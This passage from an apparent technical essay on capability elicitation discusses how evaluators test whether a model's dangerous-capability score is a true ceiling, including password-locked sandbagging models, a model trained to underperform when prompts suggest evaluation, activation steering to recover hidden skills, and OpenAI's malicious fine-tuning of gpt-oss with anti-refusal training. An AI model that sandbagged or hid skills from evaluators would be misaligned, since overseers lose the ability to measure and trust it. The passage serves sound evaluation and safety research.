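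*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* gives usable rules for planting the skill. One team trained five models, some of which hid a skill, and a second team tried to work out which ones. A model counted as hiding a skill only if the password raised its score on some task by at least 10 percentage points, the gain was statistically significant on 100 questions, and the password itself contained no help with the task. These rules exclude models that have lost the skill.

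The other models were decoys that had distracting habits, such as switching languages, but scored nearly normally. Training on correct demonstrations sometimes raised the decoys' scores too, which made it hard to tell whether a gain came from a hidden skill or ordinary improvement. An evaluator should therefore give an unlocked copy of the base model the same fine-tuning and compare its gain with that of the model being tested.

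If all three methods bring the locked copy up to the target, they can at least recover this kind of skill, which slightly favours a ceiling on the real task. If they all stop at a similar lower score, they have all failed to fully recover a skill the copy is known to have. The plateau at 42 per cent is then weak evidence of a ceiling until the team has found the fault and repeated the real runs.

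A control is easy to pass if the exercises already cover the planted skill. In the same experiment, the single demonstration that restored full performance came from the hidden task itself, and demonstrations of tasks on which the model was not underperforming did not restore it. So if the intrusion exercises cover only web applications and the planted skill is also a web application attack, the methods may recover that skill and still miss a hidden skill with routers. At least one planted skill should fall outside the exercises.

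A few successes are also weak evidence. If the methods recover all five of five planted skills, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident only that the methods miss fewer than 45 per cent of such skills. Lowering that limit to 10 per cent requires about 30 successes and no failures. The earlier caveats about password-locked models still apply even if every test succeeds.

### The same pipeline on a stronger model

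The next test is to run the same three methods, with the same data, grader and scaffold, on a model known to be more capable. If that model also plateaus near 42 per cent, something outside the model, such as broken tasks or a time limit, is probably limiting both scores. If it scores 75 per cent and the grader accepts no wrong answers, at least three quarters of the tasks are passable, and the test conditions don't explain the first model's plateau.

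Earlier work gives reasons to expect a clear difference between model sizes. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) applied one RL recipe to an 8-billion-parameter model and to the much larger Llama 4 Scout. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that a model's loss on unseen text after pretraining closely predicted its score after RL (correlations of −0.93 to −0.99). An evaluator with several sizes of one model family can therefore check whether scores keep rising with size as expected.

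If a larger model scores only slightly higher than a smaller one after the same training, the training may be limiting the larger model. Javaheri and colleagues tested published RL-trained versions of two Qwen2.5 models, both trained on the same questions, on three sets of mathematics problems. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 82.2 per cent and the 32-billion-parameter model 85.1, although the larger model did worse on the easiest set. Another team's RL recipe, with harder questions, took the same 32-billion-parameter base model to 93.6 per cent. Javaheri and colleagues suspect that the first set of training questions was too easy for the larger model. Checking only whether the larger model scored higher than the smaller one would have missed this gap of at least 8 points between the two recipes.

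The test can also mislead when the rise is large. The stronger model may have learned about routers in pretraining and need no exercises on them, while the weaker model could learn the same skill if the fine-tuning data included such exercises. A high score from the stronger model therefore rules out the test conditions as the cause of the weaker model's low score, but it doesn't rule out the fine-tuning data.

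### Replacing the data, the teacher or the grader

To test whether the agreement depends on the training materials, the evaluator replaces one of them and repeats the runs. New exercises should come from different writers, a new teacher model from an unrelated lineage, and a new training grader from someone who has not seen the old one. The final test and its carefully checked grader have to stay the same throughout, or a change in scoring will look like a change in the model.

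If replacing a component raises the score, the old component was limiting it. If the score doesn't rise, the old component is less likely to be the cause, but only if the replacement was at least as good. Javaheri and colleagues tried several replacements when they distilled a larger model into Qwen2.5-7B, which had scored 70.0 per cent before training.

| Change to the distillation run | Average score |
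|---|---|
| None | 80.1 |
| Teacher the same size as the student | 80.4 |
| Only correct answers, from eight attempts per question | 80.7 |
| Different set of questions (s1K) | 79.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B as teacher | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-14B as teacher | 54.4 |

Four of the six scores lie within about a point of one another, and none reaches the 82.2 per cent that RL achieved. This is some evidence that something other than the choice of teacher or questions kept distillation near 80 per cent. The last two rows are not evidence of a ceiling, because a run can always be made worse. The test cut answers off at 2,048 tokens, so students that copied a longer style of reasoning may have reached the limit before finishing, although the paper does not check this. Before using a new teacher, an evaluator should run it on the same test under the same limits.

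The total score can also hide a change in which tasks the model solves. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base with RL on 48,000 mathematics problems, then repeated the run with 5,000 programming problems added. They gave each model 1,024 attempts at each of 377 programming contest problems. The untrained model solved 238 and the model trained on the mixture solved 228. The model trained on the mixture failed 22 problems that the untrained model had solved, but it also solved 12 that the untrained model never did, which is headroom that the totals don't show.

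### When two things have to change together

Suppose the evaluator has a new set of exercises and a new grader for training, and wants to try both with all three methods. Testing every combination of two datasets, two graders and three methods takes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 runs. Replacing one component at a time takes nine runs, three with the old data and grader, three with only the data replaced, and three with only the grader replaced. The invented scores below show what the nine-run design can miss.

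| Training data | Training grader | SFT | RL | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 41 | 43 | 42 |
| New | Old | 42 | 43 | 43 |
| Old | New | 42 | 44 | 42 |
| New | New | 54 | 58 | 55 |

In this example, the new exercises include attacks on routers, but the old grader rejects the solutions, so RL never rewards them and the filter removes them from the demonstrations and the teacher's answers. The new grader accepts these solutions, but the old exercises never call for them. An evaluator who ran only the first three rows would see nine scores between 41 and 44 and become more confident in a ceiling that is at least 14 points too low.

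The combined effect, called an interaction, is the new grader's gain with the new data minus its gain with the old data. For RL it is (58 − 43) − (44 − 43) = 14 points. The full design also measures each separate effect more precisely, because it compares six runs with six instead of three with three. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, the standard error of each effect falls from 1.6 to 1.2 points.

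An evaluator who can't do all 12 runs should start with the first and last rows, which need only six. If making both changes at once raises the scores, the middle rows can show which change was responsible. If it doesn't, the evaluator has evidence against both causes and their combination, unless one change raised the scores and the other lowered them by the same amount.

In real RL recipes, the effect of changing one component also depends on the others. When Khatri and colleagues raised the numerical precision of one step in the calculation, the pass rate that training was approaching rose from 52 to 61 per cent. The same change made little difference in their finished recipe, which included several other improvements.

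### Training in sequence

An evaluator who already has a distilled model can train it further with RL. This needs only one more RL run, and it tests whether RL can add to what the model learned from distillation. The clearest comparison is by Javaheri and colleagues, who trained eight base models, from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, with RL, with distillation and, for the smaller models, with distillation followed by RL.

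The RL algorithm was GRPO, and RL and distillation used the same questions for a given model. For distillation, a teacher model generated one answer to each question, and the student trained on the answers once. The teacher was an RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-14B, except for the smallest student, which had a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. The scores are average pass@1 percentages on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K, Minerva Math and MATH500.

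| Base model | Before training | Distillation | RL | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Gemma, 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | not run |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | not run |
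| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | not run |

RL beat distillation on seven of the eight models, and the sequence beat both methods on all five models that received it. The Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma results matter most for a ceiling claim. On Qwen2.5-3B, distillation and RL finished 1.0 point apart, and the sequence added only 0.5 points to the better score. On the Gemma model, the two methods finished 1.2 points apart, and the sequence added 6.8 points. The methods agreed almost equally closely on both models, but the Gemma model had far more headroom.

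The pass@k results mentioned earlier offer an explanation. The researchers drew 256 answers to each question from three of the models and calculated pass@k for k up to 128. RL had raised pass@1 more than distillation had, but distillation had raised pass@k more at large k. Distillation had made correct answers possible, but not reliable, on more questions, and RL could then reinforce those answers.

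The training objectives also suggest why the methods differ in this way. Suppose RL includes a bonus of strength β for varied answers, measured by the entropy H(p). Then

E[r] + βH(p) = −β D(p ‖ p\*) + constant,

where p\* is an imaginary perfect teacher whose probabilities are proportional to exp(r/β), so that all correct answers are equally likely. With the divergence in this direction, a model can ignore many correct answers at little cost as long as it gives some of them. Distillation on a teacher's answers uses the opposite direction, so the loss is large wherever the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher writes. Javaheri and colleagues call this explanation of the pass@k results speculative.

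Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the only model that scored highest with distillation, shows how RL can reinforce a poor method. Before training, this model often answered by writing Python code and making up the code's output. These answers were right often enough that RL reinforced the habit under two different frameworks. The teacher's answers contained no code, so distillation removed the habit. An evaluator who had repeated RL with a second framework would have found agreement and still underestimated the achievable score by at least 5 points.

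The main limit of the evidence is model size. The researchers lacked the computing power for their own RL runs on models above 3 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether the sequence would help a large model. On the three Qwen models, the extra gain over RL was only 0.5 to 1.3 points, which could partly be chance, and all the tests were in mathematics. The sequence also includes more training than either method alone. To separate the effect of the sequence from the effect of extra training, an evaluator should give a second RL run the extra computing that the sequence used.

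If the sequence raises the intrusion score clearly above 42 per cent within the budget, the separate runs had not reached the ceiling. If the score also ends at 42 per cent, the case for a ceiling is only slightly stronger, because the two stages may share exercises and a grader.

### A larger budget

A longer run can show whether a method has really levelled off. Khatri and colleagues describe RL progress with a curve that rises towards an upper limit:

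R(x) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (x_mid / x)^b).

Here x is the amount of compute used, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the limit. The model reaches half its total gain at x_mid, and b controls how steeply the curve rises.

Under the formula, a score can look flat while it is still rising. Suppose a run starts at 20 per cent and has a limit of 50, with b = 1 and a midpoint at 1,000 hours of processor time. After 2,700 hours the score is 41.9 per cent, and after 3,000 it is 42.5. The difference is smaller than the usual variation between checkpoints, so the evaluator might reasonably stop. But the score would reach 45.7 per cent after 6,000 hours and 47.7 after 12,000.

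In their largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 100,000 processor-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run gave an upper limit of 64.5 per cent for the pass rate and closely predicted the second half. Three repeats of a smaller run suggested a margin of error of about 2 percentage points for the limit. A power law fitted to the same first half predicted an eventual pass rate of 100 per cent, so the estimated limit depended heavily on the shape of the curve.

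Changing the recipe can move the limit. Using a different loss function in the researchers' starting recipe raised it substantially, as did the change in precision. Allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 and using larger batches both slowed early progress but raised the limit, so a short comparison would have favoured the settings with the lower limit. Other choices, such as how to average the loss, mainly changed how quickly the model approached its limit.

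Sources disagree somewhat about which choices move the limit and which mainly affect efficiency. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists data, grader quality, context length and model architecture among those that can move the limit, and the loss function, precision and a distillation warm-up among those that more directly affect efficiency. The second list fits Khatri and colleagues' finished recipe better than their starting one. The distinction matters less for a claim about a stated budget, since a faster method may reach a score that a slower one cannot reach within it.

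According to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, an evaluator also cannot reliably identify a fitted limit unless the run is long enough to reach saturation. Cheng and colleagues tested this by fitting two curves to the first 200 steps of their RL runs. One had an upper limit, and the other rose by the same amount with every doubling of compute. Both fitted almost equally well. When the researchers continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the curve without a limit, while the run with added programming problems levelled off.

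The fitted limits on MATH500 were 100 per cent for the first run and 90 per cent for the second, although both used the same base model and algorithm. Cheng and colleagues caution that these figures do not establish long-run ceilings. They also found predictions less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to problems from the same collection as the training set, but a test of a dangerous skill may not resemble that collection.

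An evaluator can repeat the basic procedure by fitting both kinds of curve to the first half of a run, recording the predictions, and then completing the run. If the score flattens as predicted, that favours a limit for that method with those materials. It does not rule out a shared blind spot, because a missing exercise or a faulty grader lowers the limit itself, and more training of the same kind only brings the score closer to that lower limit. If the score keeps rising, the earlier plateau was not the limit, although a gain that needs more than the stated budget does not refute a claim about that budget.

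### Tools, hints, retrieval and changes to activations

Fine-tuning methods can share a weakness because they all change the weights. An evaluator can also try to raise the score without changing the weights. The simplest ways to do this need few resources, so the evaluator can try them before starting a longer run.

Giving the model better tools or a searchable library tests whether its score was limited by the scaffold or by missing facts, as happened with the filtered biology models. If retrieval raises the intrusion score from 42 to 60 per cent, the lower figure applies at most to attackers who cannot add retrieval. An unchanged score is weak evidence for a ceiling, because the model may not know how to use an unfamiliar tool. Briefly training the model to use the tool would make the test fairer.

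Hints can show which step of a long task the model fails at. Suppose the model never completes a certain intrusion exercise, but succeeds half the time when told which part of the system to examine first. This suggests it can do the rest, and training it to choose where to look might raise its score without hints. But a hint can also give away the answer, so one check is to give the same hint to a much weaker model. If that model succeeds too, the hint probably supplied the skill.

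Researchers have also recovered hidden skills by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, first recorded the activations of a model when it answered honestly and when it underperformed. About 40 pairs of recordings were enough to find the direction v in which the two differed most on average. During the test they replaced an activation h with

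h − (h · v)v + t\*v,

which sets its position along v to t\*, the value seen in honest answers, and leaves everything else alone.

This recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning did. Using a random direction recovered none of it. Hofstätter and colleagues had earlier found that adding a fixed amount to the activations did not work. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to a threshold. Accuracy stayed low until the activation had moved most of the way to its honest value, and then rose sharply.

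In another experiment, closer to an evaluator's problem, they used RL to train a model to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. The model scored 85 per cent without that cue and 4 per cent with it, and the change to its activations recovered 99 per cent of the difference. A random direction recovered 10 per cent here, so a small gain would have been weak evidence without that control. An evaluator could likewise record activations on prompts that look like ordinary work and on ones that look like a test.

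In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) switched off some of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. They chose heads whose activity became less closely linked to the activity of related heads when the model followed an instruction to underperform. In four models with about 20 to 70 billion parameters, this recovered more of the suppressed performance on MMLU than switching off the same number of random heads. Accuracy when the models answered honestly fell by at most 1.25 points.

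If such a change lifts the intrusion score above 42 per cent and a random change doesn't, the model already had a skill that all three fine-tuning methods missed. A failure means much less, because both techniques need a condition in which the model is known to perform well, and a model that scores 42 per cent under every known condition doesn't provide one. Le and colleagues also had weaker results on some models, recovering only 44 per cent of the gap in one Gemma model, and their method failed on models protected by circuit breaking, the defence described earlier.

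### An outside team

The most expensive test is to give the base model, the final test and the stated budget to people who took no part in the original runs, and have them choose their own data, teachers, graders and methods. It is best not to tell them about the 42 per cent until they finish, since it might encourage them to stop there.

If the outside team scores higher without exceeding the budget or training on the test, 42 per cent is not the ceiling. Comparing the two sets of records should then show which difference raised the score. If the team also finishes near 42 per cent, the result supports a ceiling to the extent that the team was skilled, had enough time and worked with different materials. Two teams that use the same popular training set and the same teacher may make the same mistakes, as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. The outside team should therefore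 fill in its own lineage table.

A failed search may prove little. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the second team's three or four members spent 160 hours studying the five models without training them, and judged only one correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train, they judged two correctly. But they had to tell hidden skills from ordinary improvement, while a team testing a ceiling only has to raise the score.

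### From results to conclusions

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| All three methods recover the planted skills, including one that the exercises leave out | The methods can reveal skills of this kind, which slightly favours a ceiling |
| All three methods miss a planted skill | The pipeline has a shared blind spot, and the real runs need repeating after a repair |
| A stronger model also stops near 42 per cent | The test, grader or scaffold is probably limiting both models |
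| A stronger model scores far higher | The test conditions do not explain the plateau, but the training data still might |
| New data, a new teacher or a new grader raises the score | The old materials were limiting the runs, and 42 per cent was not the ceiling |
| Good replacements, tried separately and together, change nothing | Those materials are unlikely causes, which favours a ceiling |
| Distillation followed by RL clearly beats both methods | Neither method had reached the ceiling, if the sequence fits the budget |
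| Scores stay flat when training doubles | Each method is near its own limit with these materials, but a shared blind spot remains possible |
| Tools or retrieval raise the score | The 42 per cent applies at most to attackers who lack them |
| A change to activations raises the score and a random change does not | The model had a skill that fine-tuning failed to reveal |
| An outside team scores higher within the budget | The ceiling is at least as high as the new score |
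| A skilled outside team with different materials also stops near 42 per cent | This favours a ceiling for the stated budget, more strongly the less the two teams shared |

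## A worked case: OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 117 billion parameters, in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in computer intrusion and biology, which they call malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, the level in its Preparedness Framework at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. In the cyber half of the study, several methods added little to the model's score, and all of them left it below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High.

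### The cyber evaluation

Most of the tasks were capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, security exercises in which the solver must find a hidden string of text, for example by exploiting a faulty program or breaking a cipher. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 challenges from their high-school, collegiate and uncategorised sets, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They used the model's score on a third set, Cybench, to decide when to stop training.

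The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools and could browse the web. To keep it from looking up solutions, the researchers had o3 list the websites that held write-ups or source code for the challenges, then blocked those sites.

The researchers mainly used RL, starting from a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b and using the same RL software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. The score on professional challenges rose slightly but stayed within the original model's confidence interval. The trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). These scores are pass@12, estimated from 16 attempts at each challenge.

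Wallace and colleagues also tried three other approaches. For supervised fine-tuning, they collected successful runs by a precursor of o3 on the high-school and uncategorised challenges. In a second version, they asked gpt-oss to reword each message in its own style. In "internal best-of-k" sampling, the model proposed k possible next actions at every step and chose among them. They also measured how the score grew with more attempts. They report that none of these approaches raised the score by more than four percentage points, and that none would bring the model up to o3's level.

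OpenAI also tested the models on five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attack needs several linked steps. Every model, including o3, scored zero without hints. The paper implies that hints led to some successes, but the model card states that no model solved any scenario even with hints. The two documents report results for slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain the discrepancy.

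### Two training methods with much in common

Internal best-of-k and repeated attempts don't change the weights, so they can't show what further training would add. The SFT examples came from another model, so the SFT run was also off-policy distillation. The evaluation therefore compared two training methods, RL and imitation of one teacher. A lineage table shows how much the two methods had in common.

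| Ingredient | RL | SFT | What they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b | The base model, including its earlier RL |
| Tasks | 264 high-school, collegiate and uncategorised challenges | High-school and uncategorised challenges from the same collection | All the SFT tasks |
| Answers | The model's own attempts | Successful runs of a precursor of o3, reworded by gpt-oss in one version | A developer whose RL methods shaped both models |
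| Final test | Professional challenges | Professional challenges | The test and its scaffold |

The choice of teacher alone could explain why SFT added so little. A precursor of o3 was probably no better at these challenges than o3, which finished only 3 points ahead of the RL-trained model, so even perfect imitation would have brought only a small gain. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss with RL techniques similar to those it had used for o3, and Li and colleagues found that teachers from a student's own training pipeline added little. Rewording the teacher's messages may make them easier to imitate, but it doesn't add skills the teacher lacks.

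The training tasks may also have limited both methods. Wallace and colleagues write that their training set covered cryptography well but contained no real-world zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. If the professional challenges require techniques that are missing from the easier ones, both methods would miss those techniques. An attacker with a seven-figure budget could pay experts to write more varied exercises.

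Because of these links, the two small gains would count for little more than one in the earlier Bayesian calculation. The paper also does not describe RL after SFT, which beat either method alone in Javaheri and colleagues' experiments.

### How closely the scores agree

A score that falls within another score's confidence interval has not passed an equivalence test, and Wallace and colleagues did not set an equivalence margin in advance. They acknowledge that the wide intervals on the cyber tests make it hard to say whether two models are comparable. The professional challenges are only part of a test set of just over 100, so a difference of four points may come down to a handful of challenges, or two if there were 50 professional challenges.

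The intervals labelled 95 per cent in the paper run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the resampled scores, so they cover only 90 per cent. The researchers resampled the attempts at each challenge but not the challenges themselves, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of challenges.

Resampling also lowers the pass@12 estimate. If a model solves a challenge once in 16 attempts, the unbiased estimate of pass@12 is 75 per cent, but the average over resamples is about 54 per cent. Wallace and colleagues note that their procedure can produce skewed intervals. An evaluator who repeats the study should also resample the challenges and compare the models on each challenge.

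Pass@12 may also understate the effect of RL. If training raises the success rate per attempt on a challenge from 20 to 60 per cent, pass@12 rises only from 93 to nearly 100 per cent. Several studies described earlier found that RL improves reliability more than it extends the range of solvable problems, so the gain in pass@1 could have been larger than the gain in pass@12. That gain would matter to an attacker on a live system, where each failed attempt risks discovery.

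With many more attempts, the score would keep rising. The researchers fitted the curve

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the success rate of one attempt and an α below 1 means that repeated attempts help less than independent ones would. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. The answer depends heavily on α. In an invented example, a model with p = 0.1 and α = 0.44 solves 27 per cent of challenges in 12 attempts and about 75 per cent in 367. With α = 1, it would need only 14 attempts to reach 75 per cent.

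Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced attacker could make hundreds of attempts when searching a private copy of open-source code for flaws, but that needing so many would deter one who wants to stay hidden on a live network. The capability ceiling is higher in the first case because the attacker can make more attempts.

### Zero on the cyber ranges

When models all score zero, their agreement is weak evidence of a common ceiling, because pass/fail scores on long tasks can hide progress. OpenAI ran 30 trials for each evaluation. A model that fails 30 independent attempts at a scenario could still have a true success rate of up to about 9.5 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence). At that rate, it would have a 70 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts.

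A model that keeps scoring zero on the five ranges is unlikely to be able to carry out a complex attack alone in the same scaffold. The ranges are simpler than real company networks, and Wallace and colleagues expect that a security professional could solve all of them. To support the stronger claim of a ceiling, an evaluator would also need the number of steps that each version of the model completed.

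### What the failures suggest

The researchers read the model's failures and found that few were specific to security. The model misjudged time limits, waited on slow commands, made formatting errors when calling tools, ignored hints and gave up too early on promising approaches. They argue that gpt-oss had already been trained extensively on general work of this kind, so it is unsurprising that more training on security exercises helped little.

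That explanation fits the results, but it suggests possible room for improvement as well as a limit. A better scaffold could remind the model how much time remains, stop slow commands or repair badly formatted tool calls. Wallace and colleagues list their simple scaffolds as a limitation and cite studies in which performance improved when one agent kept track of the plan and delegated tasks to others. Training on varied long tasks might also help more than training on further CTF challenges.

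The test may have understated how much browsing can help. According to an automated classifier, the trained model did not try to browse in 74 per cent of cases, and browsing turned up helpful information in only 4 per cent. But the evaluator had to block every site with a write-up or source code to prevent cheating on published challenges, which may also have removed general reference material that a real attacker could use. With new challenges that have no published solutions, the evaluator could unblock these sites.

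### The best case for a ceiling

The strongest argument for Wallace and colleagues' reading is based on gpt-oss's earlier training. OpenAI had already trained the model with RL on a wide range of problems in programming, mathematics and science, and had taught it to use tools. If that training had brought out most of what the model could do, we would expect little further gain from RL on 264 more exercises, imitation of a slightly better model or a choice among several actions.

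Two common causes of a false plateau, refusals and grading errors, are also less likely here. According to the paper, the original model never refused the cyber tasks, so safety training was probably not hiding much skill. A flag is either right or wrong, so there is less room for grading errors than with a free-form answer.

The release decision did not require a precise estimate either. OpenAI judged o3 well below High in cybersecurity, and gpt-oss scored slightly lower than o3 on the CTF challenges and no better on the ranges, so an underestimate of four or five points would probably not have changed the decision. An evaluator can accept this argument without believing the model had reached its ceiling.

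The comparison with o3 needs care, however, because the scaffold or the tasks may be limiting both models. The published results also compare a version of gpt-oss trained on CTF challenges with the ordinary version of o3. The comparison would have been a better check on the procedure if o3 had received the same extra training.

The assumed seven-figure budget could have paid for much more than the methods tested. At five dollars per processor-hour, one million dollars buys 200,000 hours, about a tenth of the 2.1 million that OpenAI reports for training gpt-oss-120b. That could pay for long RL runs or continued pretraining on security text. The paper does not report how much compute the cyber run used, and OpenAI listed estimates of fine-tuning costs as follow-up work.

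### Why biology came out differently

In biology, the same RL software did raise scores substantially on many tests. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain to rewarding the model for answering requests it had learned to refuse, which brought refusals close to zero, and to training it to use a web browser while working on biology questions. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20 per cent.

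This result is a partial positive control. It shows that the team's methods could remove refusals and make use of browsing when these mattered, but not that they would have found a hidden skill in hacking.

No model reached the median expert's score of 42 per cent on ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. The trained model beat o3 on only one of the four main biology tests, by one point. Taking the model's most common answer from several attempts at the same question did not help.

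To make some of the training material for this skill, the researchers had o3 insert errors into published procedures, then trained gpt-oss to identify them. If o3 tends to insert obvious errors, gpt-oss gets little practice at finding subtle ones. Since o3 scored below the experts on ProtocolQA, its errors may not have covered everything the test required. Training on exercises written by laboratory scientists would test this explanation.

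Missing knowledge may also have limited the scores. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of the pretraining data and cut several other biology datasets by about half. To check whether this had lowered the scores, Wallace and colleagues gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, which was trained without the cut. The two models scored about the same on biology, as they did on general tests. The researchers suggest that further pretraining on biology might not quickly help an attacker much.

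The comparison supports that suggestion only weakly, because it concerns the datasets that OpenAI reduced, not the documents its filter removed, and because the two models differed in other ways. The researchers say that adding the filtered documents back might produce further gains. Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that filtering can leave a gap that modest fine-tuning does not fill.

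### METR's review

Nobody outside OpenAI repeated the fine-tuning. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that the experiments needed infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major developers have, so it asked outsiders to review its methods instead. One of the reviewers was METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities.

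METR (2025) saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini after malicious fine-tuning. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR reports that OpenAI's review led to one material edit, the removal of a comparison between the draft and the published paper, but did not change METR's conclusions. METR's recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, which would rule out a large new data collection or a second full set of runs.

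METR made 17 recommendations. METR says OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but the totals in METR's own table add up to eight. METR classed one urgent recommendation as only partly addressed, which may explain the difference. OpenAI adopted five of METR's seven recommendations on elicitation, but only two of its six on additional evaluations. According to the model card, all the outside reviewers together made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

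The most useful correction was to ProtocolQA, which mattered particularly because o3 had already passed the expert baselines on the other three biology evaluations. METR asked for further checks on the test, and an earlier version turned out to overstate performance. OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models. METR also advised training on material closer to ProtocolQA, so OpenAI added the exercises with errors inserted by o3.

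METR remained dissatisfied that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for deciding that a model has reached High capability. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Without knowing the thresholds, an outsider can't tell how large an underestimate would have changed the decision, or choose a margin for an equivalence test.

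METR's review makes simple mistakes in the biology evaluation less likely, but it is a much weaker check than an outside team's own attempt to raise the score. METR did not assess the merits of releasing the weights, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider what might happen if an actor with more resources than the assumed attacker retrained the model and published the new weights.

### Later results

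Tests published since then are consistent with the cyber estimate but test it only weakly. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compared gpt-oss-120b with three other open-weight models, without fine-tuning any of them for attacks. With ten attempts of up to 15 minutes each, gpt-oss-120b solved 11 of Cybench's 40 challenges, the most of the four. It did not fully break into any of ten practice machines from the training platform Hack The Box. When given help after each failed step, it completed an average of 41.9 per cent of the intermediate steps.

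Meta also noticed what it calls "soft refusals", in which gpt-oss-120b described how to approach a challenge but did not carry out the steps. Wallace and colleagues had reported no refusals on their cyber tests. Both observations may be correct, since the scaffolds and challenges differed, but a check that counts only outright refusals would miss soft ones. Wallace and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss with anti-refusal training, which also stayed below o3. Evaluators should still read the transcripts for answers that stop at general advice.

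In biology, Meta found that its own model performed at or below the level of the other open models, including gpt-oss-120b. Meta did no adversarial fine-tuning in biology either, so the comparison cannot confirm or refute OpenAI's estimate of how much capability an attacker could add by fine-tuning.

Evidence from other models gives more reason for caution. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) raised an agent's score on a set of CTF challenges by more than 40 per cent of its starting value, using eight processor-hours ($40 at five dollars an hour) and no outside help. A small budget can therefore be enough for a gain of this size when the starting agent is easy to improve.

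*Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports larger gains from SFT alone. The paper describes three open-weight Qwen models trained for security work and tested on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which an agent must reproduce vulnerabilities in real open-source software.

| Model | Before SFT | After SFT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 9.75 | 51.29 | 41.54 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29.07 | 50.07 | 21.00 |
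| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.51 | 63.24 | 8.73 |

The second model is close to gpt-oss-120b in total size, so the small gain Wallace and colleagues got from SFT doesn't hold for all models of that size. Better or more varied demonstrations might have helped gpt-oss too. But the model with the highest starting score gained the least, which fits their argument that a well-trained model has less left to gain. Because the tests, training data and base models all differed from OpenAI's, these results can't show which explanation applies to gpt-oss. The obvious experiment is to train gpt-oss-120b on the same demonstrations and test it on the professional CTF challenges.

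Stronger teachers have also become available. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. An attacker could train gpt-oss on the outputs of either open-weight model, or use that model instead. The assumption that a precursor of o3 was a reasonable teacher may have been sound in August 2025, but it quickly became outdated.

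Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. In its 2026 report, Meta assumed an attacker with no expertise in developing language models and left malicious fine-tuning to future work. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, has published preliminary cyber results for Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model. It compared benchmark scores but didn't estimate how much capability an attacker could add by training the model further.

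None of these later results comes from an attempt to fine-tune gpt-oss-120b for computer intrusion with a budget like the one OpenAI assumed. They do not refute OpenAI's estimate, but nobody has independently tested it. In a later version of their paper, Wallace and colleagues write only that they believe the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited. This claim concerns what the release added to models already available, and it can be true even if the model's capability ceiling is well above the measured score.

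### A claim with its budget and conditions

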